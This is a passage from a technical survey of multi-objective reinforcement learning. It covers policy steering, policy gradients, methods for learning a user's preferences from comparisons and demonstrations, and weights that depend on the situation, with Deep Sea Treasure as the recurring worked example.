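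Steering replaces the random choice with a deliberate one. Mannor and Shimkin (2001) designed it for tasks that go on indefinitely, where the user specifies a target region for the long-run average reward. Roijers and colleagues explain that the agent follows one policy until the average leaves the region and the agent is back in a chosen reference state. It then finds the direction from the current average to the nearest point of the region and switches to the policy that best matches this direction.

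The same idea works trip by trip in Deep Sea Treasure. Suppose the target is an average of at least 50 units of treasure and at most 11 steps per trip. The first trip, to the largest treasure, takes 19 steps, which is too slow, so the submarine next fetches the smallest. The averages are now 62.5 units and 10 steps, which meets the target. Another trip to the smallest treasure lowers the average haul to 42 units, so the submarine returns to the largest, which brings the averages back to 62.5 and 10. Steering keeps the running averages near the target without relying on chance.

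If the designer knows the transition probabilities, planning can find the best stochastic policy exactly for some non-linear functions. Perny and Weng (2010) did this for the Chebyshev function using linear programming. Average returns depend linearly on how often the agent takes each action in each state, so minimising the largest shortfall across objectives can be written as a linear program.

### Policy gradients

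Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in whatever direction improves the final score. They can therefore do without the Bellman equation. For SER with a differentiable function, Skalse and Abate suggest following the gradient

$$\nabla f(\mathbf{V}^\pi) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial V_i}\, \nabla V_i^\pi .$$

This is the gradient of a weighted sum whose weights are the slopes of $f$ at the policy's current performance. As the policy improves on one objective, the weights change, and training shifts toward the objectives where improvement now raises $f$ most.

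The agent has to estimate its current performance from a limited number of episodes, and errors in the estimate distort the weights. Suppose the user's utility is the logarithm of average treasure, and the submarine is following the coin toss. The slope of the logarithm at the true average of 62.5 is 0.016. An agent that estimates the average from a single trip will calculate a slope of either 1 or 0.008. These average about 0.5, roughly thirty times too high. Larger batches reduce the bias but require more data. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an estimator that reduces the bias as a large batch would, with little extra data. For concave functions, it achieves the best rate known for ordinary reinforcement learning, at which halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

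For ESR, the standard method is Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), which Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé proposed in 2018. It adapts REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The agent plays an episode, adds up the reward vectors, applies $f$ to the total, and changes the probability of each action it took according to the result:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\mathbf{R})] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\, f(\mathbf{R}) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{c}_t) \Big]$$

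The policy takes the reward collected so far, $\mathbf{c}_t$, as an input, so it can act differently after a good start than after a bad one. In ordinary REINFORCE, the agent can leave out rewards it received before an action when computing the update for that action, because the action did not affect them. EUPG has to keep them because they determine how much later rewards are worth.

EUPG works with hard thresholds because it doesn't need the slope of $f$, but they can stall learning. Suppose a trip scores 1 if the submarine brings back 20 units within 15 steps, and 0 otherwise. A submarine that moves at random will rarely succeed, and until it does, every episode scores 0 and the estimated gradient is zero. Policy gradients also tend to find the best policy near the starting point, which may not be the best overall.

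An experiment by Mertens and colleagues suggests that EUPG can miss the best policy even in a small problem. The problem was to assign three workers of different skill to three toxic tasks over 30 days. Each worker's utility falls along an S-shaped curve as their monthly dose rises, passing 0.5 at a dose of 400, and total utility is the sum across workers. EUPG learned to rotate the workers so that each one's dose stayed near 400. An SER method instead protected the two more skilled workers by shifting exposure to the third. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the two criteria lead to different policies.

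The utility function suggests another explanation. If all three workers receive doses of about 400, the total utility is about 1.5. If the least skilled worker always does the most toxic task, the other two stay well below 400 in nearly every month, and the total is above 1.9 under ESR as well. EUPG therefore did not maximise its own objective, and with only three runs per method, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the criterion from that of the algorithm. The rotation is fairer, but the formula does not favour it because its curve is almost flat at high doses, so exposing a worker who is already far over the limit to more toxins barely lowers the total utility.

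## Obtaining the preference from the user

Before training starts, a designer has to choose a scalarisation function and its parameters. The designer can set these directly, derive them from prices or a contract, or infer them from the user's choices or behaviour. These methods differ in how much the user has to do and in what they assume about the user's utility.

| Source | What the user does | What the designer assumes |
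|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Nothing | The chosen units make the objectives equally important |
| Hand-tuned weights | Reacts to the behaviour of trained agents | Good behaviour in tests means the weights are right |
| Money prices | Nothing, if every objective has a price | The user values outcomes at those prices |
| Written targets | States how much is enough | Exceeding a target is worth little or nothing |
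| Comparisons | Chooses between outcomes | Choices follow a stable utility, apart from errors |
| Demonstrations | Performs the task | The user acts almost optimally |

### Weights, prices and service targets

Tuning weights by hand works poorly when the agent's behaviour changes in jumps. In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, the agent goes to either the smallest or the largest treasure, and neither result shows how far the weights are from the user's preference.

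If the objectives have known prices, the user can calculate the weights instead of guessing them. Suppose treasure sells for 10 coins a unit and the submarine costs 100 coins a step, so that a step is worth 10 units of treasure. The trips to the smallest and largest treasures are equally good when a step is worth 6.8 units, so at 10 units the submarine should fetch the smallest. If a step costs 50 coins, it is worth only 5 units, and the submarine should fetch the largest.

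A written target can supply part of a preference. Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Power Consumption and Performance of Computing Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller at IBM that limited the power of web servers. With a mean response time of $T$ milliseconds and a power draw of $P$ watts, the reward was

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.01\,P & \text{if } T \le 1000,\\ 2 - T/1000 - 0.01\,P & \text{if } T > 1000. \end{cases}$$

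The researchers set the 1,000-millisecond target and the factor of 0.01 themselves. They took the shape of the function from typical service agreements, under which a provider gains nothing by beating the target but always gains by reducing a violation. The factor was a tunable coefficient, not derived from an electricity price, and they chose it to favour performance strongly, which they say data centres commonly wanted.

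The coefficient still implies that, once responses are slower than the target, saving 10 watts is worth another 100 milliseconds of delay. To derive this exchange rate from the business's costs, the researchers would have needed the penalty for slow responses and the price of power. The kink at the target caused no trouble in training because the formula scores each time interval separately.

### Why outcomes are easier to judge than weights

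A submarine's owner who is asked how many units of treasure a step is worth can't know which treasure the answer selects without working through the map. An answer of five selects the largest treasure, and an answer of eight selects the smallest. The owner could instead choose between 50 units in 14 steps and 124 units in 19, which only requires imagining two trips.

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) argues that numbers are an unnatural way to express preferences. People can easily say that they prefer one film to another, but not that they like a film "0.4 much". Ratings also change with mood, which may depend on something as trivial as the weather, while comparisons are more consistent over time. The evidence for this comes from earlier research, since the paper's own experiments tested different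 kinds of comparison against each other and did not include ratings.

They also recommend showing users only achievable outcomes. Asking about an impossible trip, such as 124 units in one step, would waste a question and might give the user unrealistic expectations. Hayes and colleagues see a similar advantage in asking for preferences during training, when users can respond to the trade-offs the agent has discovered.

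Reliable ratings carry more information than comparisons. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) studies a learner that observes a numerical utility and the reward for each objective after every choice. If that utility is a weighted sum, each rating gives an equation for the weights, whereas a comparison gives only an inequality. Two error-free ratings of different trips would then determine the weights on treasure and time.

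### How answers narrow the weights

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume that people usually choose the outcome with the higher utility, and make more mistakes when the two are close. The logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry model, expresses this as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))/\tau}},$$

where $u$ is the user's utility and $\tau$ sets how noisy the answers are. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. If $A$ is better by much more than $\tau$, the user almost always chooses it.

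Suppose first that the user never makes a mistake and has a weighted-sum utility, with weight $w$ on treasure and $1-w$ on time. Someone who prefers the longer of two trips must have

$$w > \frac{\text{extra steps}}{\text{extra steps} + \text{extra treasure}}.$$

For the smallest and largest treasures, this boundary is the threshold of about 0.128. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer rules out the weights on one side of a straight line through it.

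When users make mistakes, an answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. Suppose the program assigns a probability of 50% to each of the weights 0.1 and 0.2, and sets $\tau$ to 5. A user with a weight of 0.2 would choose the largest treasure over the smallest with probability 0.88, and a user with a weight of 0.1 would do so with probability 0.31. If the user chooses the largest, Bayes' rule raises the probability of 0.2 from 50% to 74%. The same answer again, if independent of the first, would raise it to 89%.

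### Choosing the next question

A question is useful only if its answer could change which policy the agent should follow. Asking whether the user prefers 74 units in 17 steps to 50 in 14 gives a boundary weight of 3/27, or about 0.111. If the user prefers the 74, the weight is above 0.111, and the best trip could still be either extreme. Asking the user to choose between the two extremes identifies the best trip with one question, provided the answer is reliable and the utility is a weighted sum.

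*Interactive Thompson Sampling for Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandits* (Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé, 2017) uses random draws to find such questions. In a multi-armed bandit, which has no states, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", and receives a reward. Interactive Thompson sampling (ITS) learns the arms' average rewards and the user's weights at the same time. It makes two random draws from the rewards and weights that are still plausible, and asks the user to compare arms when a different arm is best under each draw.

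Suppose the ten direct trips are the arms and the agent already knows their rewards. If it draws weights of 0.09 and 0.3, the smallest treasure is best under the first weight and the largest is best under the second, so the agent asks the user to choose between them. If both weights are above 0.128, the largest treasure is best under both and the agent has no reason to ask. The agent asks less often as it collects answers, because the same treasure is more often best under both weights.

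### Two answers that no weighted sum fits

Now suppose the user prefers 50 units in 14 steps to both extremes. Preferring it to 124 units in 19 steps requires

$$50w - 14(1-w) > 124w - 19(1-w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w < 5/79 \approx 0.063.$$

Preferring it to 1 unit in one step requires

$$50w - 14(1-w) > w - (1-w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w > 13/62 \approx 0.210.$$

No weight satisfies both conditions. If the user meant both answers, the user's utility is not a weighted sum of the objectives, and asking more questions about the weights cannot resolve the conflict.

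A program that assumes a weighted sum may still return a weight, because the logistic model can treat either answer as a mistake. With $\tau$ at 5, the best fit is a weight of about 0.1, which gives the pair of answers a probability of 7%. An agent trained with this weight fetches the smallest treasure. Other weights would do no better, since they lead to either the smallest treasure or the largest, and the user has rejected both. If the program also estimates $\tau$, the fit keeps improving as $\tau$ grows and the model comes closer to treating the user's answers as random.

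One contradictory pair of answers could be a mistake. If the user gave the same two answers on three separate occasions, their probability under the best weighted sum with $\tau$ at 5 would be about 1 in 2,500. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but people remember what they said, so asking different questions about the same trade-off gives better evidence than repeating the same ones.

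The way ITS chooses questions can hide a utility that is not a weighted sum. Once ITS has learned the rewards, its questions only compare the smallest and largest treasures, and any single answer is consistent with some weight. To test the form of the utility, the designer has to include questions about outcomes that no weighted sum would select.

Several other forms fit both answers. The treasure worth 50 is the best of the ten under the rescaled Chebyshev function with equal weights, and also for a user who needs at least 50 units and then wants the shortest trip. Asking for a choice between 24 units in 13 steps and 124 units in 19 steps distinguishes these two users. The Chebyshev user prefers the shorter trip because the larger of its two shortfalls is 0.813, compared with 1 for the longer trip. The user who needs 50 units prefers the longer trip. If only single trips matter (the ESR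 criterion), the two original answers also rule out every lottery between the extremes, since a lottery cannot beat the better extreme.

### Gaussian processes for utilities of unknown form

Designers can also avoid choosing a formula in advance. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which gives every outcome an estimated utility and a measure of uncertainty. A function called a kernel sets how much one outcome's utility tells the program about another's. A common choice is

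$$k(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}' \rVert^2}{2\varphi}\right),$$

which makes nearby outcomes have similar utilities. A larger $\varphi$ extends this similarity over longer distances. The model of choice is almost the same as before, except that it adds normally distributed errors to both utilities. If each error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the user prefers $A$ with probability $\Phi\big((u(A)-u(B))/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The program can only calculate the updated distribution approximately.

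Zintgraf and colleagues choose each new outcome by its expected improvement, the average amount by which its utility might exceed that of the best outcome so far. An outcome can score well because its estimated utility is high or because the estimate is very uncertain. In their pairwise version, the user compares the new outcome with the winner of the previous round.

A Gaussian process has no built-in assumption that more of an objective is better, so Zintgraf and colleagues add comparisons that the user never sees. In Deep Sea Treasure, they assume that the user would prefer 124 units in one step to any real trip, and any real trip to 1 unit in 19 steps. They also use an equally weighted sum of the objectives as a first guess at the user's preference. In simulations this guess helped early on but reduced performance later, so they dropped it after five questions.

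The kernel assumes that utility changes smoothly. This suits a user whose satisfaction grows gradually, but not one who needs exactly 50 units to pay a debt. After learning that this user likes the treasure worth 50, the program will predict that the one worth 24, which takes only one step fewer to reach, is fairly good too. Asking the user more questions can correct this error.

A user can find their favourite of ten known trips without a Gaussian process by comparing the first with the second, then the winner with the third, and so on. This takes nine comparisons if the user makes no mistakes. A model of the utility becomes useful when there are too many outcomes to compare one by one, when the user's answers are noisy, or when the agent is still finding out which outcomes are achievable.

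### Job offers and traffic lights

Zintgraf and colleagues tested their method on 50 people recruited online. The participants compared job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home, and length of the probation period. Each participant read a description of an imaginary person's preferences, which the researchers had based on a known utility function, and answered on that person's behalf. They had one minute for each of three kinds of question:

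- In pairwise questions, they compared the current winner with one new offer. They answered about 15.
- In ranking questions, they placed each new offer in an ordered list. They answered between 8 and 10.
- In clustering questions, they picked a best offer and sorted the rest into two groups. They answered between 8 and 10.

In simulations, ranking did best overall and pairwise comparison did worst. With people, all three kinds of question led to offers of similar utility. Participants most often named ranking as their favourite, although slightly more of them found it too much effort. The study shows that people can answer such questions quickly, but it provides little evidence of how well the method finds their own preferences, because they were acting on someone else's.

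The researchers then worked with two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam, who had to choose traffic light settings for a busy area. The simulations covered 256 settings and 11 objectives, such as delays and queue lengths in different directions. Removing dominated settings left 75. The experts continued until they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
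| Time for pairwise questions | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time for ranking questions | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Both experts preferred ranking and chose the same setting with it, but they ended with different settings when they answered pairwise questions. At least one expert's final choice must therefore have depended on the kind of question, so the result of one session may not be the user's true preference. Nobody knew the experts' real utilities, so the study could not measure how much utility either of them lost.

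### Asking while the agent is still learning

Errors are easier to measure with simulated users. Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, replaced the weighted sum in ITS with a Gaussian process. Their algorithm, Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS), works as follows in each round:

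1. It draws one plausible set of average rewards for the arms and removes any dominated arms.
2. It draws two plausible utility functions and finds the best arm under each.
3. If the two arms differ, and their observed rewards differ significantly at the 1% level, it asks the user to compare them.
4. It plays the best arm under the first utility function and records the reward.

In one test, the user's utility was proportional to the product of two objectives. The best arm had average rewards of (0.4, 0.4) and a utility of 1. Two other arms, at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), had a utility of about 0.56. Under any weighted sum, at least one of these two arms scores 0.5 or more, while the best arm scores 0.4. ITS therefore lost utility throughout the test, while GUTS learned to choose the best arm.

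A larger test compared GUTS with an algorithm that knew the true utility function from the start, using 30 random problems with 20 arms and two objectives. After 1,500 rounds, GUTS had 5.8% more cumulative regret, which is the total utility lost by not always playing the best arm. GUTS could ask a question in every round here, but the researchers also tested it with a wait between questions, because real users would need time to answer.

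| Rounds to wait after a question | Extra regret after 500 rounds | Questions, as a share of those asked without waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.6% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 38.8% | 45.4% |

GUTS tolerated errors of up to about 10% of the best arm's utility but became unstable at 20%. Its disadvantage was also larger with four and six objectives, because learning a utility function with more inputs takes more answers.

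*Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that plans ahead to decide when to question the user and when to gather more data about the arms. This planning made the agent significantly more likely to find the best arm than agents that asked questions at fixed intervals.

#### Steering the search for policies

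These bandit methods do not involve the long training that full reinforcement learning needs. In a Delft master's thesis, *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, Zeng (2025) lets the user steer that training. In every round, the user picks a favourite from the policies found so far. The algorithm then continues only with policies that are nearly as good as the favourite, or better, on every objective. If the favourite has value $z$ on an objective, the minimum is $z - \delta\sqrt{|z|}$, where $\delta$ sets the margin.

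In Deep Sea Treasure with $\delta = 1$, choosing 50 units in 14 steps would set a minimum of 42.9 units and a maximum of 17.7 steps. Of the ten direct trips, only those to the treasures worth 50 and 74 would remain. Picking a favourite takes less mental effort than stating target levels or describing which objectives should improve, but repeated requests during long training runs can still tire the user.

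Zeng tested the method with simulated users who always picked the policy closest to a target. The table shows how many of five runs reached each target before time ran out, both for this method and for the same algorithm without a user.

| Problem and target | With user | Without user |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Mountain Car, short time | 5 | 0 |
| Mountain Car, low fuel use | 5 | 3 |
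| Running robot, balanced | 3 | 5 |
| Running robot, high speed | 1 | 4 |
| Running robot, low effort | 5 | 1 |

Steering helped most when the user strongly favoured one objective and the problem was easy to learn. On the running robot, the narrow limits often trapped the search near a mediocre policy, and the simulated user kept choosing that policy. A real user might have noticed the lack of progress and picked something else.

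*Conciliator Steering* (Pyykölä, Bochenina and Ruotsalainen, 2024) requires even less from the user. Its algorithm takes the user's order of priority among the objectives and transfers reward between them to find a suitable policy under ESR. The paper reports that the algorithm found user-preferred policies in Deep Sea Treasure with simple interaction. A user can easily rank treasure above time, but that ranking does not specify whether 74 more units of treasure are worth five more steps, so the algorithm has to make assumptions about the trade-off.

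### When the objectives are unknown too

All these methods use known objectives with observed rewards. Preference-based reinforcement learning often lacks this information and infers a single reward from a person's choices between whole episodes. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several unknown objectives. The person can say that the first episode is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Earlier methods usually discard the last answer, but it can reveal a conflict between objectives.

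Their model extends the logistic one. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the list of utility differences between the two episodes, with one entry for each of $d$ objectives. Each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

$$\text{first: } \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \quad \text{second: } -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \quad \text{equal: } \alpha, \quad \text{incomparable: } \gamma\sqrt{d}\,\operatorname{std}(\boldsymbol{\delta}) + \beta.$$

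The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. The person is more likely to answer "incomparable" when the differences between the two episodes vary more across objectives, for example when one episode is much better on one objective and much worse on another.

Drago and colleagues prove that unlimited answers would be enough to learn the total utility of every episode exactly, but not the separate objectives, assuming that each objective is linear in known features and the comparisons are varied enough. With two objectives, the data do not show which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data equally well. For example, if two episodes differ by (3, −1, 1) or by about (3.31, −0.15, −0.15) on three objectives, the differences have the same sum and spread, so every answer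 is equally likely in both cases. Yet one episode is better than the other on two objectives in the first case and on only one in the second.

This is less serious for a single policy, because a policy that is best for the total of the learned objectives is also best for the total of the true ones. It becomes a problem if the user later wants to change the balance, because a weight of 0.7 on "objective 1" means little when nobody knows what objective 1 is. With finite data, training can also stop at a solution that is only locally best. The general bound on the resulting error includes a term that depends on how often the person answers "incomparable" and does not shrink with more data.

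In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, the user compares options on each objective separately. For example, a technician might ask the user which setting of a robotic aid is more comfortable and then which uses less energy. The technician still wouldn't know from the answers how much extra energy use the user would accept for more comfort.

### Inferring a preference from demonstrations

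Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that explains observed behaviour. The user only has to perform the task, or the designer can use existing records. In the basic problem, many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour because it makes all behaviour optimal.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, resolves the ambiguity by assuming that people choose better trajectories more often, but not always:

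$$P(\xi \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}(\xi')}}.$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory and $\boldsymbol{\phi}(\xi)$ lists its totals on each objective. The program adjusts the weights until the model's average totals match those in the demonstrations.

This can fail badly when the user's utility is not a weighted sum. Suppose the owner fetches the treasure worth 50 on every trip, and the program considers only the ten direct trips. To match an average of 50 units and 14 steps, it needs a weight of about −0.04 on each unit of treasure and +0.49 on each step. These weights would mean that the owner dislikes treasure and enjoys long trips. Ruling out such signs doesn't solve the problem, because the best fit then gives time no weight, and an agent trained on it heads for the largest treasure.

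A further difficulty is that demonstrations may come from several people with different preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drivers who obey the same traffic laws but prefer either short routes or scenic ones. Its method, MOCI, estimates how likely each trajectory is to come from each type of person, then updates each type's weights. MOCI also looks for states that are forbidden to all types. It marks a state as forbidden only if nobody visited it and marking it makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely.

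MOCI was tested on small grids with 20 simulated trajectories, half from a walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. Neither walker could enter water. MOCI recovered each walker's favourite terrain, and its mean squared error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, against 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Separating the walkers into types contributed little to that accuracy. In a further test over 50 sets of demonstrations, a version that assumed one type had an error of 0.027, against 0.023 for the version with two.

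MOCI must be given the number of types in advance. It also wrongly marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither walker had gone there. The same could happen in Deep Sea Treasure. If every demonstration ends at the treasure worth 50, the program may treat the unvisited squares beyond it as forbidden, when the owner just had no reason to go that far.

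## Weights set by the situation

A person's preferences can depend on circumstances. An alert driver may want the fastest route home but, when tired, may prefer a longer road on which the car can steer itself. A designer can express both preferences with a rule that sets the weights for each situation. How hard it is to train an agent with such a rule depends on when the agent receives the weights and whether they can change before the task ends.

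| Weights | Example | What the designer has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow from the state by a known rule | Time matters more in deep water | One policy, trained in the usual way |
| Announced at the start of each episode | Today's price of treasure | A policy that takes the weights as an input, or a new training run for each price |
| Drift while the agent works | A price that moves during the trip | The same, and preferably a model of how the price moves |

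### A rule that depends on the state

Suppose the weights are a known function $\mathbf{w}(s)$ of the state and apply to whatever the agent earns there. The agent then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}(s_t)\cdot \mathbf{r}_{t+1}\Big].$$

When the weights depend on the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP with the scalar reward $\mathbf{w}(s)\cdot\mathbf{r}$, so Q-learning works unchanged. One policy is enough because the rule that sets the weights from the state is fixed. The agent must observe whatever the weights depend on. For example, if time matters more in a storm, the submarine needs some way to detect storms.

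In Deep Sea Treasure, suppose each step subtracts 4 units of treasure from the score if it starts in the top five rows and 12 if it starts lower down. The largest treasure, worth 124, lies nine squares to the right of the start and ten squares down. A submarine that crosses along the surface and then dives takes 14 steps in the top five rows and 5 below them, so it scores 124 − 56 − 60 = 8. Another that dives earlier, and covers the last three squares to the right at depth, takes 11 steps in the top rows and 8 below, and scores −16. Both routes take 19 steps, so they would tie under any fixed weights. The smallest treasure scores −3, so the trip to the largest is worth making by the first route but not by the second.

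### Weights announced at the start

Market prices are natural weights, but they may be unknown during training. Suppose each step costs 60 coins and the price of treasure changes daily. The submarine should fetch the largest treasure when the price is above about 8.8 coins a unit and the smallest when it is below. A policy trained for a price of 10 coins will fetch the wrong treasure whenever the price is below that threshold.

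The designer can retrain whenever the price changes, which is reasonable if prices change monthly and training takes an hour. Otherwise the weights have to become part of the state. Each state is then a pair $(s, \mathbf{w})$, where $\mathbf{w}$ stays constant until the episode ends. The result is still an ordinary MDP, but a larger one, and training has to cover many weights. A table for 11 weightings of Deep Sea Treasure would have about 2,640 entries instead of 240. For weights that can take any value, the usual solution is a preference-conditioned policy.

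With a language model, the designer can write the weights into the prompt. One method in *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for a maze task with four objectives: reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. The prompt contains each objective's weight and an instruction to maximise the weighted score. Each training example has one random weighting, fixed throughout training. The model therefore never trains on the same example under two weightings, and has to learn the effect of the weights from differences between examples.

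### Weights that drift

Roijers and colleagues call weights "dynamic" when they change while the agent is learning or working. The agent has seen all the past weights but may not know the next ones. Hayes and colleagues point out that this differs from a change in the environment. Only the preference changes, so what the agent has learned about the environment is still true.

An agent that takes the current weights as an input can react to a change in them but can't prepare for one. Suppose treasure sells for 10 coins a unit when the submarine leaves, each step costs 60 coins, and the buyer pays the price at the time of arrival. If the price holds, the trip to the largest treasure makes a profit of 100 coins, while the trip to the smallest loses 50.

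Now suppose the price may halve after nine steps. If it does, the submarine should still carry on, because the remaining ten steps cost 600 coins and the treasure sells for 620. But the whole trip then loses 520 coins. If $q$ is the probability of the fall, setting out for the largest treasure is better only when

$$100 - 620\,q > -50, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q < 0.24.$$

An agent trained only on episodes with constant prices will set out whatever the risk of a fall in price. *Robust Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Preferences* (Buet-Golfouse and Pahwa, 2023) adds the preference to the state and models how it changes, with a constant preference as a limiting case. An agent trained this way can learn to allow for a fall in price, provided prices in training move roughly as they do in use.

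#### Reusing earlier policies

Retraining from scratch every time the weights change wastes earlier work. *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan and Tadepalli, 2005) describes a method that stores a limited number of policies. When the weights change, the method chooses a suitable stored policy and improves it. With a weighted sum, this choice can be quick because the agent needs only a stored policy's value vector to score it under the new weights.

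The method relies on a few policies performing well across the infinitely many possible weights. Natarajan and Tadepalli found that a few policies did so in two test problems, network routing and a version of the problem in which a donkey has to choose between two plates of food. The convex version of Deep Sea Treasure shows why this is plausible. An agent needs nine policies to have an optimal one for every weighting. But a submarine that stores only four, for the treasures 1, 3, 9 and 19 steps away, always comes within about 0.67 units of treasure of the best policy, whatever the penalty per step.

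Reuse helps less at first in the original version. If the agent has stored only the one-step trip to the smallest treasure, it must learn almost the whole 19-step trip when the weights first favour the largest. After that, it has the only two policies it will need. The 2005 method uses tables, and *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as infeasible for problems that require neural networks or other approximations.

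### Priorities that change with the state

The example of the tired driver comes from *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015). Its model uses rankings of the objectives instead of weights. The designer divides the states into groups, ranks the objectives separately for each group, and gives each objective a slack, which is the amount of it the agent may sacrifice to improve the objectives ranked below it.

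In each state, the agent calculates the value of every action for the top objective and keeps the actions that are within a small margin $\eta$ of the best. Among these it repeats the procedure for the next objective, and so on down the list. If the slack for the whole task is $\delta$, the margin for each decision is

$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

An agent that gave up $\eta$ at every step would lose $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$ in total.

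This margin is very cautious. With a discount factor of 0.9, a slack of 10 seconds lets the agent give up only one second per decision. The agent would reject a self-driving road that adds 8 seconds at a single junction, even if it lost no time anywhere else. Tercan and Prabhu object that slacks small enough to guarantee convergence are generally too tight to express what users want, such as arriving at most 20% later than by the fastest route. Wray and colleagues accept that designers can relax the bound in practice, but then lose the guarantee.

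Wray and colleagues tested the model on road maps of parts of ten American cities. The car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour, and an attentive driver had a 10% chance of becoming tired on each move between junctions. The first priority was to minimise travel time when the driver was attentive, with a slack of 10 seconds, and to minimise time spent driving by hand when the driver was tired. On a map of central Boston, the planner chose a direct route for the attentive driver and a longer self-driving one for the tired driver. The model can therefore express the intended behaviour, although the test involved no real drivers.

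Planning took longer than with a weighted sum, but the extra time was not prohibitive. Boston took 11,481 seconds, compared with 10,596 for the weighted sum, and Austin took 433 seconds, compared with 99. A version for graphics processors reduced the time for Boston to 393 seconds.

Wray and colleagues prove that a single set of weights cannot always produce the same behaviour. In their four-state example, two states require the weight on the first objective to be exactly 1/3, and the other two require it to be exactly 2/3.

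#### States that disagree with each other

These orderings differ from the scalar reward $\mathbf{w}(s)\cdot\mathbf{r}$, which applies each state's weights only to the reward earned in that state. An ordering applies the agent's current priorities to everything that follows. An attentive driver therefore judges the whole remaining journey mainly by its duration, even any part they will drive while tired. The driver may choose a fast road without self-driving and regret it once tired.

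Wray and colleagues show that the groups of states behave like players in a game. The optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium, so no group can do better by changing only its own actions. But every group can sometimes do better if they change their actions together. The proof that the algorithm converges needs the extra assumption that the group with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed.

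An agent can get trapped in a loop when its priorities differ between contexts. Suppose a hospital robot prioritises speed in corridors and quiet in wards. It repeatedly enters a ward to take a short cut, then turns back to avoid disturbing the patients. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) avoids this by computing a separate policy for each context and combining them into one policy without cycles. The method worked in simulations and on a mobile robot.

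### Priorities that serve a higher goal

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, let the agent learn the rule that maps states to weights. They draw on a psychological theory in which emotions change the priority of competing goals, so that a hungry person looks for food and a frightened one for safety. They use "emotional preference" only for this function and do not claim that the agent feels anything.

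The researchers first train a preference-conditioned policy on the ordinary objectives and then freeze it. At every step, a second network observes the state and chooses the preference weights for the frozen policy. This network's only reward is 1 for each step the agent survives. Its actions are the choices of weights, so training it is an ordinary single-objective problem.

The main test was a 3 × 3 grid with a fruit tree and a box holding one to three batteries. The agent started with 6 units of energy and used one unit per action. Fruit earned points for achievement, and a battery refilled the agent's energy. Running out of energy ended the game with a penalty on achievement, but the agent could end the game without the penalty by asking for help. Liu and colleagues compared the learned weights with fixed weights, two handwritten rules, and an agent trained directly on survival. They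 averaged the results over 200,000 episodes.

| Agent | Steps survived | Fruits collected | Games ended by asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly on survival | 16.00 | 0.09 | 3% |
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 | 64% |
| Hand-written rule: energy first while batteries remain | 14.53 | 1.24 | 100% |
| Best fixed weights (0.5 each) | 12.88 | 1.75 | 100% |
| Hand-written rule: energy first when energy is low | 11.81 | 1.47 | 90% |

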